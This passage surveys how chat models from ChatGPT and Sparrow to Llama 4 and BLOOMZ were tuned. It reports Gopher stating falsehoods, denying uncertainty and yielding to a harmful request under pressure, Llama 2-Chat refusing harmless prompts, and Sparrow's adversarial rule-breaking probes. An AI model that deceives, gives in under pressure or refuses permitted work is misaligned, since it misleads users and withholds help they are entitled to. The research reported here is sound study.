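### ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and said it had used the same method as for InstructGPT, with slightly different data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could draw on suggestions from a model. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data into dialogues and combined it with these conversations. It also started from a newer base model in the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022.

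In March 2023, OpenAI published a comparison of the base GPT-4 model and its tuned version on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams written for people. The base model averaged 73.7 percent and the tuned model 74.0 percent. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining.

Tuning did make GPT-4 much worse calibrated. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70 percent of the answers it gives a 70 percent probability are correct. A common measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into groups by the model's confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

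ECE = Σ (n_g / n) × | accuracy_g − confidence_g |

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and n is the total number of answers. On part of MMLU, the base version of GPT-4 had an error of 0.007, so its confidence differed from its accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. After PPO, the error rose to 0.074.

The mathematics of RLHF suggests why exam scores and calibration behaved so differently. In pretraining, a model minimises its log-perplexity by giving accurate probabilities, but the RLHF objective doesn't reward accurate probabilities. Its exact solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty, then rescales the results to add up to one. If a model accurately gives answer A a probability of 60 percent and answer B 40 percent, the reward model scores A one point higher, and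 β is 0.5, then A's probability rises to about 92 percent. The model still picks A and is right 60 percent of the time, so its exam score stays the same while its confidence is far too high.

This example assumes that the reward model favours the more likely answer, and GPT-4's tuning was certainly more complicated. But Ouyang and colleagues had noticed something similar when they tested InstructGPT for social bias. The tuned models seemed more certain of their choices whether or not those choices matched a stereotype.

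The GPT-4 comparison is stronger evidence than the InstructGPT preference tests that knowledge comes from pretraining, because it tests the same base model before and after tuning and measures correct answers. But it covers only multiple-choice questions with worked examples in the prompt, which suit a base model well because the examples show it what to do. OpenAI reported that the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model resists popular misconceptions, and that tuning improved the base model's score greatly.

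OpenAI has since published much less about how it tunes its models. It wrote in its GPT-5 system card (August 2025) that it uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to work through a problem in a long internal chain of thought before answering. For sensitive requests, it had changed the training to reward the most helpful answer that stays within its safety rules, whereas earlier models had learned either to comply or to refuse. Unlike the InstructGPT paper, the card doesn't give the number of labellers, prompts or comparisons used.

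### Gopher with a prompt

DeepMind first made Gopher conversational without changing its parameters. When Rae and colleagues gave the base model only the question "What am I thinking?", it continued with a diary-like story, blog-like text or a list of further questions. They then put a prompt of about 800 tokens before each conversation. The prompt described a polite, knowledgeable assistant called Gopher and showed it answering a user's questions, saying it was not a doctor and declining to give political opinions. A program added each new message in the same format and cut off Gopher's reply when the model began to write the user's next line.

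The prompted model could hold a decent conversation about cell biology, but it also produced confident falsehoods. It gave the wrong winner of the 2021 US Open and then denied any uncertainty about its answers. In another conversation it offered to look up facts, which it could not do. It refused one request for ways to make someone's life miserable, but complied in another conversation after the user insisted.

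Without the prompt, larger Gopher models gave more toxic responses to toxic text than smaller ones did. With it, toxicity stayed level or fell slightly as model size increased, perhaps because larger models were better at following the prompt's instruction to be respectful.

Rae and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue. They searched Gopher's web data for passages in which two speakers alternate, as in an interview transcript, and trained the model on about 5 billion tokens of this text. People compared the fine-tuned model with the base model, with both given the same prompt. In 1,400 ratings, they preferred the fine-tuned model 50 percent of the time, plus or minus 4 percentage points.

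This surprised the researchers, but the new training text came from Gopher's own pretraining data, and nobody had selected it for helpful or truthful answers. More conversations probably taught the model little that the prompt had not already brought out. OpenAI's dataset of 13,000 prompts with carefully written answers was tiny in comparison but far more useful.

### GopherCite

People who rate a model's answers often can't tell whether a factual claim is true, so a reward model trained on their ratings may learn to favour answers that merely sound right. To make the raters' job easier, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, tuned the 280B Gopher model to accompany each answer with a quotation from a web page. The resulting model, GopherCite, sends the user's question to Google, reads the pages that come back, and writes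 an answer followed by a page's title and a quotation from it. While the model writes the quotation, a program allows only words that continue an exact passage from the page.

Menick and colleagues at DeepMind had base Gopher generate example answers instead of paying people to write them. They put a few examples in the prompt, had the model produce tens of thousands of answers with quotations, and asked raters which were good. They kept about 5,000 for SFT, which they stopped after only 60 small updates to preserve the base model's variety and general abilities.

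Raters judged whether each answer was plausible (a reasonable reply to the question) and supported (the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true). They also chose between pairs of answers. The training data came only from raters who had agreed with the researchers on at least 85 percent of test comparisons. DeepMind trained a 7B model from the Gopher family on 33,242 rated pairs to serve as the reward model. For reinforcement learning, it used advantage actor-critic (A2C), an older algorithm than PPO. Like PPO, A2C compares each score with a value model's prediction, but it doesn't limit the size of each update. DeepMind also added a KL penalty, as OpenAI had.

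The table gives the percentage of answers that raters found both plausible and supported. The short questions come from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and the others come from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Most figures have a margin of error of 6 to 8 points because the two test sets have only 115 and 121 questions.

| System | Short factual questions | Requests for explanations |
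|---|---|---|
| Prompted Gopher, quotation chosen by a program | – | 42 |
| SFT, one answer | 50 | 36 |
| SFT and reinforcement learning, one answer | 61 | 46 |
| SFT, best of 64 answers | 80 | 58 |
| SFT and reinforcement learning, best of several | 75 (of 64) | 67 (of 16) |
| Human-selected answer and evidence | 83 | – |

Reinforcement learning raised the score for a single answer by about 10 points on both sets. Sampling 64 answers from the SFT model and keeping the one the reward model scored highest raised it by 30 points on the factual questions and 22 on the explanations. This means a lightly tuned Gopher could already write a good supported answer to most of the factual questions, though often not on its first try. With the same selection from 64 answers, the model trained with reinforcement learning did no better than the SFT model on these questions. Menick and colleagues suspect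 that reinforcement learning had made its answers too similar, so there was less to choose from. They had also trained it more on explanations than on factual questions.

Menick and colleagues also fine-tuned Gopher models with 1.4, 7 and 280 billion parameters and used the same 7B reward model to select from each one's answers. Larger models received clearly better ratings. These results and those from the three sizes of InstructGPT are useful evidence that the base model matters, but each set compares only different sizes within one model family.

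GopherCite could also reply "I don't know" when the reward model scored its best answer below a chosen threshold. When it declined 30 percent of the questions, the share of good answers among the rest rose to about 90 percent for factual questions and 80 percent for explanations.

An answer can be supported by a quotation and still be false. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59 percent of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22 percent truthful and informative, about the same as for prompted Gopher (21 percent). When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. A system that must quote something has no easy way to give the true answer here, because people don't write web pages to deny that Red Bull makes you grow wings. GopherCite's answers were truthful less often than prompted Gopher's (22 percent compared with 31) because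 it attempted nearly every question, while prompted Gopher was more often evasive.

### Sparrow

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) introduced Sparrow, which extended this approach to whole conversations and added 23 rules, such as not to make threats, claim to have feelings or offer financial advice. Sparrow started from Chinchilla, DeepMind's smaller and better-trained successor to Gopher, with a prompt adapted from Gopher's.

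Raters read unfinished conversations and chose the best of several replies, some with evidence from a web search and some without. DeepMind collected about 50,000 new comparisons and reused 23,000 from GopherCite. In a separate task called adversarial probing, raters received one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and recorded whether they had succeeded. This task produced 14,576 conversations.

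A separate reward model was trained on each kind of data. One predicted which reply people would prefer. The other was given a conversation, a rule, and a question asking whether Sparrow had followed the rule, and it predicted "Yes" or "No". Because the rule was part of the input text, one model could handle all the rules, using what Chinchilla had learned about language in pretraining to process them.

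Raters who judged the same conversations agreed more about whether any specific rule had been broken than about whether the conversation was harmful in general. Their agreement scores were 0.53 and 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In an experiment with 538 conversations, the reward model given the rules did better than a general safety classifier trained on the same data. When comparing one conversation that broke a rule with one that did not, the reward model ranked them correctly 85 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the classifier.

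During reinforcement learning Sparrow mostly talked to itself, playing both the user and the assistant. The conversations began with questions from a dataset, parts of conversations with people, or hostile questions that Chinchilla had written. Each of the assistant's replies earned

reward = preference score + average rule score − penalties for length and bad format

DeepMind rescaled the preference and rule scores before adding them so that neither would dominate because of its units. Both scores were necessary because when Glaese and colleagues trained a version on preferences alone, it broke the rules more often than prompted Chinchilla, even though people liked its replies much more.

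The finished Sparrow generated eight candidate replies, half of them after a web search, and returned the one its reward models scored highest. When people tried to make it break a rule, it did so in 8 percent of conversations. It broke most rules far less often than prompted Chinchilla did, but was no better at avoiding stereotypes, insults, subtle slights, or medical and legal advice. DeepMind had collected less data on these rules, partly to spare the raters distress.

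When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78 percent of the time. Chinchilla with only a prompt reached 71 percent when the same reward models, which were trained on human feedback, chose the best of its eight replies, and the SFT version reached 76 percent. On this measure, changing the model's parameters added only a few points to what the base model could do with web search and reward models choosing among its replies.

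Tuning also increased social bias, which Glaese and colleagues measured on a scale from 0, where a model favours stereotypes and their opposites equally, to 1, where it always favours stereotypes. Reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.06 to 0.10 on a test of pronouns and occupations. On questions that didn't contain enough information to answer, the score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, largely because the tuned model was less likely to reply that the answer was unknown. None of the rules could easily prevent this, because each reply can look harmless when a rater sees it alone.

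### Why Sparrow started from Chinchilla

DeepMind had good practical reasons to replace Gopher with Chinchilla, which scored higher on most tests with a quarter of the parameters. A chatbot also has to reply quickly, and Glaese and colleagues describe GopherCite as the larger and slower system.

Memory was probably just as important. Sparrow's reinforcement learning used five models at once: the one in training, a frozen copy for the KL penalty, and three reward models (two for preferences and one for rules). At two bytes per parameter, a copy of Chinchilla takes 140 gigabytes and a copy of Gopher takes 560. Even with Chinchilla, DeepMind had to save memory by freezing the first 64 of the model's 80 layers and sharing them among all five models. Each model then needed only 16 layers of its own, for a total of 144 layers in memory instead of 400.

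Sparrow and GopherCite did roughly equally well when Glaese and colleagues compared them on 121 requests for explanations. Raters found 54 percent of Sparrow's answers and 59 percent of GopherCite's plausible and supported, a difference well within the margin of error. When raters saw both answers, they preferred Sparrow's 63 percent of the time. Sparrow chose each answer from four candidates and GopherCite from sixteen. Because Sparrow's model was also a quarter of the size, generating its candidates took roughly a sixteenth of the computing.

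Chinchilla's better pretraining may have contributed to Sparrow's improvement over the earlier Gopher-based system, but too much else changed to tell. Sparrow's reward models had 70 billion parameters instead of 7 billion and were trained on more than twice as many comparisons. The training method and the way of presenting evidence also differed. OpenAI's successive systems are hard to compare for the same reason, since ChatGPT had both a newer base model than InstructGPT and new dialogue data. To separate these causes, DeepMind would have had to apply Sparrow's training to Gopher as well, which would have taken about four times as much compute. Outsiders could not run this comparison because they had neither model's weights.

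## How LLaMA models were tuned, from Alpaca to Llama 4

When Meta gave researchers the weights of the first LLaMA in February 2023, university groups could tune a strong base model themselves. They couldn't afford a team of labellers like OpenAI's, so they generated their training examples with a model that OpenAI had already tuned.

### Alpaca and Vicuna

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) tuned LLaMA-7B at Stanford for less than $600. They gave text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 series, 175 human-written instructions with answers as examples and had it write more in the same style. This produced 52,000 different instructions with answers for less than $500. SFT took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100.

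The five student authors then compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89, but it seemed to make up facts more often. For example, it gave Tanzania's capital as Dar es Salaam, which has not been the capital since 1974.

Two weeks later, LMSYS, a group of researchers from several universities, released a larger imitation model, *Vicuna* (2023). They tuned LLaMA-13B on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT, so they didn't have to pay for the answers. Training cost about $300. LMSYS thought the questions used to test Alpaca were too easy to show differences between good chatbots, so it had GPT-4 write 80 harder ones and score the answers out of 10. Vicuna's total score was 92 percent of ChatGPT's.

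LMSYS called this test "fun and non-scientific". Even untuned LLaMA-13B got 74 percent of Vicuna's total when GPT-4 compared the two, so a score of 92 percent doesn't mean that Vicuna had nine tenths of ChatGPT's ability. GPT-4 was also poor at judging mathematics and code, which were among Vicuna's weaknesses.

Imitation was cheap because Meta and OpenAI had already paid for the expensive parts. Pretraining LLaMA-7B took Meta about 82,000 GPU-hours, compared with 24 for Alpaca's SFT. OpenAI had paid for the human feedback that shaped its models' answers, and a model trained to copy those answers gains some of the benefit without a reward model or new comparisons. However, OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' output to develop competitors, and the first LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use, so Alpaca was for research only.

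### What imitation failed to copy

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how much of ChatGPT's ability this kind of training passes on. They tuned GPT-2 1.5B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B on up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly ChatGPT conversations. On 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

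However, imitation training didn't improve the models' scores on three tests with correct answers: MMLU, Natural Questions (factual questions) and HumanEval (programming). Adding more data sometimes lowered the scores. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both explained a reinforcement learning method with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly right and the imitation model's was completely wrong. A crowd worker without the relevant knowledge could easily miss the difference. Gudibande and colleagues had left programming out of the human comparison because crowd workers couldn't judge it reliably.

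Imitation worked much better for a single narrow task. After training on 6,000 examples modelled on Natural Questions, the LLaMA models came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. Those examples were too few to contain most of the facts in the test, so some of the gain probably came from better use of what LLaMA had learned in pretraining.

A larger base model improved both the human ratings and the test scores, while more imitation data did little for either. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should concentrate on better base models. The comparison is useful because the tuning stayed the same, but GPT-2 is older than LLaMA and was trained on different data, so only the two LLaMA sizes isolate the effect of scale. The result is also limited to small amounts of imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues thought that matching ChatGPT broadly from a weaker base would take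 a dataset much closer in size to the pretraining text, and they weren't sure this was feasible.

### Llama 2-Chat's examples and comparisons

Meta's own first serious attempt at an assistant was Llama 2-Chat, released in July 2023. Touvron and colleagues gave the first detailed public account of RLHF at this scale. They began SFT with public instruction datasets but found many of them too uniform and too poor in quality for dialogue. They set aside millions of these examples in favour of 27,540 that they had commissioned from annotators, and the results improved notably. (LIMA, an experiment from the same year, used only about a thousand examples.)

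Meta then checked 180 examples by hand and found that the tuned model's answers were often as good as the annotators'. It therefore paid people to compare answers rather than write more of them.

An annotator wrote a prompt, saw answers from two versions of the model, and chose one. The annotator also rated the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Meta used pairs instead of the longer rankings OpenAI had used so that it could cover more prompts. It collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356.

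### Two reward models

Helpfulness and safety can conflict. For example, detailed instructions for making a bomb would help the person who asked for them but would be unsafe. Touvron and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each standard. They thought it would be hard for a single model to learn both, since it would also have to distinguish hostile prompts from ordinary ones.

The helpfulness model correctly predicted annotators' choices in 63.2 percent of helpfulness comparisons and 62.8 percent of safety comparisons. The safety model scored 64.5 percent on safety but 56.2 percent on helpfulness, not much better than guessing. The two standards therefore differ, but these figures don't measure how well one model trained equally on both would have done.

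Many of the pairs were close, which helps explain why accuracy was only in the low sixties. When annotators called one answer significantly better, the safety model matched their choice 94 percent of the time and the helpfulness model 81 percent. When annotators were unsure or saw a negligible difference, both models matched their choice about 55 percent of the time.

Meta used the strength of each preference in training by adding a margin m to the usual loss:

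loss = −log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) − m )

If the reward model scores the preferred answer at 2.0 and the other at 0.5, the loss is 0.20 without a margin. A margin of 1 raises the loss to 0.47, so training pushes the scores further apart. Meta set larger margins for stronger preferences. In the published comparison, using a margin raised accuracy only from 62.5 to 63.0 percent. An extra loss term for safety had a much larger effect, raising the share of unsafe answers that the safety model caught from 73 to 90 percent.

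Touvron and colleagues started both reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that they would have the same knowledge as the chat model. A reward model that can't identify a false statement may reward it. Larger reward models were also more accurate when trained on the same comparisons, so a weak base model would have made both the answers and the scoring worse.

### Five rounds of RLHF

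Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat, RLHF-V1 to V5. A reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the chat model's answers start to differ from those the reward model was trained on. Before each new round, Meta therefore collected comparisons between answers from the latest models and retrained the reward models on them. Touvron and colleagues also checked the results against a more general reward model, trained on public data, and saw no sign that the chat model was learning to exploit Meta's reward models.

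The first four versions used only rejection sampling, with answers from the 70B model. V3 learned only from V2's answers and got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions. Touvron and colleagues say this fixed the problem, but they give no figures.

For the last version, Meta applied PPO after rejection sampling. Rejection sampling tries many answers from a fixed model, while PPO tries one answer per prompt but updates the model after every batch. PPO needed a single reward, which Meta chose as follows:

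R = safety score, if the prompt is tagged as risky or the safety score is below 0.15

R = helpfulness score, otherwise

On Meta's test set, 89 percent of the answers that fell below this threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55 percent of all unsafe answers. The tags on risky prompts gave some protection against the rest. PPO ran for 200 to 400 steps. Each step took about five and a half minutes on the 70B model, so a run took roughly one day.

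Early versions also stopped following standing instructions, such as to act as a certain public figure, after a few turns. To fix this, Meta added the instruction to every user message, sampled the model's answers, then deleted the instruction from all but the first message and trained the model on the resulting conversations. In a test of whether the model could still give its assigned name or hobbies, accuracy without this training fell from 100 percent at the second turn to 10 percent at the fourth and zero at the sixth. With the training, it stayed at 100 percent through turn 20.

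### What tuning changed in Llama 2

Touvron and colleagues tested all four sizes before and after tuning. The table gives the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative, and the percentage of toxic answers on ToxiGen, a test of hateful language about social groups.

| Size | Truthful, base | Truthful, tuned | Toxic, base | Toxic, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 33.3 | 57.0 | 21.3 | 0.00 |
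| 13B | 41.9 | 62.2 | 26.1 | 0.00 |
| 34B | 43.5 | 67.2 | 21.2 | 0.02 |
| 70B | 50.2 | 64.1 | 24.6 | 0.01 |

Tuning affected truthfulness and toxicity more than the size of the base model did. The tuned 7B model was more truthful than the untuned 70B model, and tuning reduced the gap in truthfulness between the two sizes from 17 points to 7. Toxicity almost disappeared at every size. However, Meta tuned the smaller models on answers that the 70B model had written, which helped them.

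Meta deliberately left toxic text in Llama 2's pretraining data. Touvron and colleagues report that base models trained on less filtered text needed fewer tuning examples to become reasonably safe. That would be a direct effect of pretraining on tuning, but they published no measurements of it.

Safety training also made the model too cautious at times. In an experiment that varied the amount of safety data, average helpfulness stayed the same, and even with all the data the model wrongly refused only about 0.05 percent of ordinary prompts. It wrongly refused a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

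### The comparison with ChatGPT

With GPT-4 as the judge, the final Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT in more than 60 percent of comparisons. The results were closer with human judges. On about 4,000 prompts, each rated by three people, the 70B model won 36 percent of the time, tied 31.5 percent and lost 32.5 percent.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that Llama 2-Chat equals ChatGPT. Meta had given both models the same one-paragraph opening instructions, and when it removed them from ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's share of wins rose to 44 percent. That increase was larger than the original gap between its wins and losses. Raters often disagreed, especially when the models were close, and they judged only the last reply in each conversation. When both models answered a factual question correctly, raters sometimes preferred Llama 2-Chat for its style.

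According to Touvron and colleagues, the prompts also included no programming or reasoning tasks. Leaving these out probably helped Llama 2-Chat a lot, because its base model scored 29.9 percent on the coding benchmark HumanEval, while GPT-3.5 scored 48.1. On MMLU the two models were nearly level, at 68.9 and 70.0.

Llama 2-Chat 34B beat Vicuna-33B on more than three quarters of prompts. Tuning on Meta's million human preference comparisons may well have helped more than tuning on copied ChatGPT conversations, but Vicuna also started from the older LLaMA, so the gap could be due to the tuning, the base model, or both.

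### Llama 3 and the change to DPO

Meta tuned Llama 3 in six rounds and replaced PPO with DPO. In each round, it collected new comparisons, trained a reward model and used it for rejection sampling from 10 to 30 answers per prompt. It then ran SFT on the chosen answers and other data, followed by DPO. Although DPO itself doesn't need a reward model, Meta still used one to select much of the training data.

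*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* says Meta chose DPO over PPO because DPO took less computing for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Meta also considered reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO less stable and harder to scale. The paper gives no figures for these claims, so outsiders can't tell how large the advantage was or how carefully Meta had tuned PPO.

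Meta used mainly the newest comparisons for DPO, whose answers came from the best models of earlier rounds, to keep the fixed set of answers close to what the current model would write. It also discarded pairs that annotators had rated as similar in quality. Meta dropped the margin from the reward model's loss because it had brought little further benefit with so much more data.

Meta made two changes to DPO. First, it excluded from the loss the special tokens that mark the end of a message. These tokens appear in both preferred and rejected answers, so the loss pushed their probability up and down at once, and Meta suspected that this made some models repeat themselves endlessly or stop abruptly. Second, it added a small ordinary SFT term on the preferred answers, because DPO compares only the changes in the two answers' probabilities, and its loss can fall even when the preferred answer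 becomes less likely. For example, suppose training lowers the log probability of the preferred answer by 2 and that of the rejected answer by 10. With β at 0.1, the value Meta used, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37, although the model is now only about a seventh as likely to give the preferred answer.

Models now generated most of the tuning data, including more than 2.7 million examples about code. The 8B and 70B models improved significantly when trained on code from a stronger model, but training the 405B model on its own code didn't help and sometimes made it worse. Meta solved this by automatically checking each solution for errors and running tests, having the model revise solutions that failed, and keeping only those that eventually passed. About 20 percent of the solutions were wrong at first but became correct after revision.

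This fits the earlier work on imitation fairly well. Gudibande and colleagues had found that imitation could teach a narrow skill, and Meta's code data was narrow, plentiful and checked. The strongest model had no better model to copy, so it needed outside information, which came from the tests.

Meta did extra pretraining for some of the tuning data, to get better answers for annotators to compare. It took a copy of the partly trained model and continued pretraining it on a trillion tokens, mostly code. It made a similar specialized model for languages other than English.

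### Llama 4 and the return to reinforcement learning

Meta reversed part of this recipe in April 2025. According to *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta tuned Llama 4 Maverick with light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. Maverick has 400 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active per token. "Online" means that the model learns from answers it has just written. The announcement doesn't name the reinforcement learning algorithm or explain how Meta scored the answers.

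According to Meta, too much SFT and DPO restricts what the model tries during reinforcement learning, which lowers its accuracy in reasoning, programming and mathematics. This is plausible because reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model produces. DeepMind had suspected a related loss of variety in GopherCite.

For Llama 4, Meta had Llama models grade the SFT examples by difficulty and removed more than half of them as too easy. For Behemoth, a model of nearly two trillion parameters that was still in training, it removed 95 percent of the examples. During reinforcement learning, Meta kept testing the current model on the prompts and retained only those of medium or high difficulty. For Behemoth it also dropped prompts with "zero advantage", where the scores gave the model nothing to learn from. Earlier work on Llama 3 had shown that hard examples matter, because a strict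 quality filter for code removed mostly difficult problems and benchmark scores fell until Meta rewrote the hardest examples to pass the filter.

Meta calls the improvement from harder prompts a "step change" but published no comparison with the old recipe. Its scores for base and tuned models provide some indirect evidence. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary with almost the same title as Meta's own, reproduces them. The table gives percentages on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Scout is the smaller Llama 4 model.

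| Model | Base | Tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61.6 | 73.4 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 58.2 | 74.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 62.9 | 80.5 | 17.6 |

The base versions of Maverick and Llama 3.1 405B score nearly the same, but after tuning Maverick leads by 7 points. Scout starts behind the 405B model and ends slightly ahead. The base models were given five worked examples and the tuned models none, so the change in each model's score doesn't measure the effect of tuning exactly. Still, the test conditions at each stage were the same for all three models, and the new recipe is a likely reason for Llama 4's larger gains.

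Meta's explanation may not be the only one. Mid-training could also have prepared Llama 4 to gain more from reinforcement learning. Outside tests of RLVR on Llama and Qwen models showed in 2025 that base models differ in how much they gain. Meta would have had to apply both recipes to the same base model to test its explanation properly.

Meta also advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. That score came from what Meta called an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, so it isn't good evidence of how well the released weights perform.

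Meta also used imitation during pretraining. For most of its training text, Maverick learned from both the actual next token and the probabilities that Behemoth gave to possible next tokens. Meta reports substantial improvements but again gives no figures. Maverick trained on about 22 trillion tokens, so this was imitation on the scale that Gudibande and colleagues had doubted was feasible. Maverick's base version had therefore learned from another model before tuning began.

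Meta used distillation for Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer too, and gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before its release.

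## How BLOOM, Pythia, Falcon and StableLM were tuned

The developers of BLOOM, Falcon and StableLM tuned their models mainly on data that other groups had collected or generated. EleutherAI released Pythia only as base models and left the tuning to others. None of these projects collected human comparisons on Meta's scale, but researchers used Pythia to measure how the results of RLHF change with the size of the base model.

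### BLOOMZ

BigScience turned BLOOM into BLOOMZ by multitask fine-tuning, which is SFT on many standard language tasks rewritten as instructions. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues (2022) started with P3, the English task collection that was used to train T0 and that OpenAI had also tried on GPT-3. They added 30 multilingual datasets and called the result xP3. It covers the same 46 human languages as BLOOM's pretraining corpus, plus code, and 39 percent of it is English. The instructions are in English even when the text they refer to is not. For some African languages, such as Twi, the only task is translation.

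BLOOMZ trained on 13 billion tokens of this material, about 4 percent of the number used to pretrain BLOOM. Only the answers counted towards the loss, and a one-word answer counted as much as a long one.

Sutawika and colleagues then tested the model on three kinds of task they had left out of the tuning: working out what a pronoun refers to, choosing the right ending for a passage, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Without worked examples, untuned BLOOM scored close to chance on all three. BLOOMZ did much better, and the gap between tuned and untuned models grew with model size.

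The benefits of tuning also carried over to other languages. When Sutawika and colleagues tuned BLOOM on the English-only P3, its score for choosing endings in other languages rose by more than half. BLOOM had apparently learned these languages in pretraining and needed only English examples to learn what the tasks required. InstructGPT's ability to follow French instructions had suggested the same thing, but the evidence from BLOOM is stronger because its tuning data was deliberately restricted to English. This transfer is useful because many languages have little task data.

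Scores on XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another, rose even for languages that BigScience had not intentionally included in either stage of training. BLOOM's pretraining data probably contained a little text in these languages by accident. Thai made up about 0.006 percent of the pretraining text that the team checked, which would be some 20 million tokens if the share were the same across the whole corpus. A model might score above chance on XNLI without understanding much of the language, for example by using the overlap between the two sentences. Sutawika and colleagues looked for such a clue and found one, but thought it too weak to explain the result.

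BLOOMZ performed much worse when the instructions themselves were not in English. On XNLI, where guessing gives 33 percent, it scored 53.0 percent with English instructions and 40.4 percent with human-translated ones. Adding machine-translated instructions to the tuning data raised the score with human-translated instructions to 43.9 percent but lowered the score with English instructions to 49.0 percent.

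Sutawika and colleagues used the same data to tune mT5, a multilingual model from Google, and called the result mT0. It has 13 billion parameters to BLOOMZ's 176 billion, yet it scored higher on three of four multilingual tests, by 10 points, 9 points and almost nothing. BLOOMZ led by 5 points on the fourth, XNLI. The team attributes mT0's better results to mT5's longer pretraining, on a trillion tokens, and its different design, in which one part of the network processes the input and another generates the answer. The comparison can't separate these causes, but it suggests that BLOOM was a poor starting point for its size.

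BLOOMZ was still far from being an assistant after multitask fine-tuning. Most answers in xP3 are a single sentence, so the model learned to give short answers. Its translation and summarisation scores rose at first, then fell as training continued. On HumanEval, the programming test, its solutions had 70 percent fewer characters than BLOOM's, and the share it solved on the first try fell from 15.5 to 12.1 percent. Preventing the model from ending its answers too early worked better than changing the data, and raised one translation score by 9 points.

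BLOOMZ also had only a space between the instruction and the answer, so if a user typed "Translate to English: Je t'aime" without a full stop, the model might continue the French before translating. The tuning used no human preferences, so it didn't teach BLOOMZ which of two correct answers a person would rather read. OpenAI's labellers had strongly preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 tuned on T0's data, and BLOOMZ would probably have done badly in a similar test.

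### Dolly 2.0 and OpenAssistant

Pythia became a popular base for assistants in the spring of 2023 because companies could use it commercially. Databricks, a data software company, had already released a chatbot called Dolly, trained on Alpaca's examples. SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that customers most often asked whether they could use Dolly commercially. OpenAI's terms prohibited this, so Databricks invited its 5,000 employees to write new examples in a contest.

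Databricks employees wrote about 15,000 instructions with answers, in categories taken from the InstructGPT paper, and the company used them to tune Pythia models of three sizes. Databricks' *dolly-v2-12b Model Card* compares each tuned model with its base model on seven tests of reading, science and common sense. The geometric mean of the scores rose from 52.3 to 54.5 percent for the 2.8B model, from 54.4 to 57.3 for the 6.9B model and from 56.0 to 56.8 for the 12B model. The tuned 12B model therefore scored slightly lower than the tuned 6.9B model. After tuning, the 12B model's score on BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions, was more than 10 points lower.

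Databricks says the 12B model follows instructions surprisingly well compared with untuned Pythia but struggles with mathematics, programming, facts and humour. It also lost some of Pythia's abilities, such as writing a well-formatted letter. Tuning on 15,000 examples changed how Pythia behaved but did not make up for its limited pretraining.

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project organised by the non-profit LAION, aimed to collect data for the whole RLHF process. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated messages through a website. Each conversation is a tree that starts with one prompt. Several volunteers write alternative replies, and each reply can lead to further messages. Other volunteers rank the replies to the same message, which provides comparisons for training a reward model. The site awarded points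 for good contributions, and moderators used a "Trollboard" to find the worst contributors.

The dataset contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages, mostly English and Spanish, and 10,968 finished trees. A small number of contributors wrote much of it, so it may reflect their tastes more than would be expected from the number of volunteers. The project trained its first assistant from Pythia-12B with SFT and later moved to LLaMA. Other developers used the data to tune their own models, and it stayed in use longer than the Pythia assistant.

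### Reproducing OpenAI's RLHF results with Pythia

Pythia's most valuable use has been in research on RLHF itself. In 2020, two years before InstructGPT, OpenAI used human feedback to train models to summarise Reddit posts and found that larger models gained more. Outsiders had trouble reproducing such results because small programming choices can make reinforcement learning fail. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the whole process with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They ran every stage four times at each size with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training.

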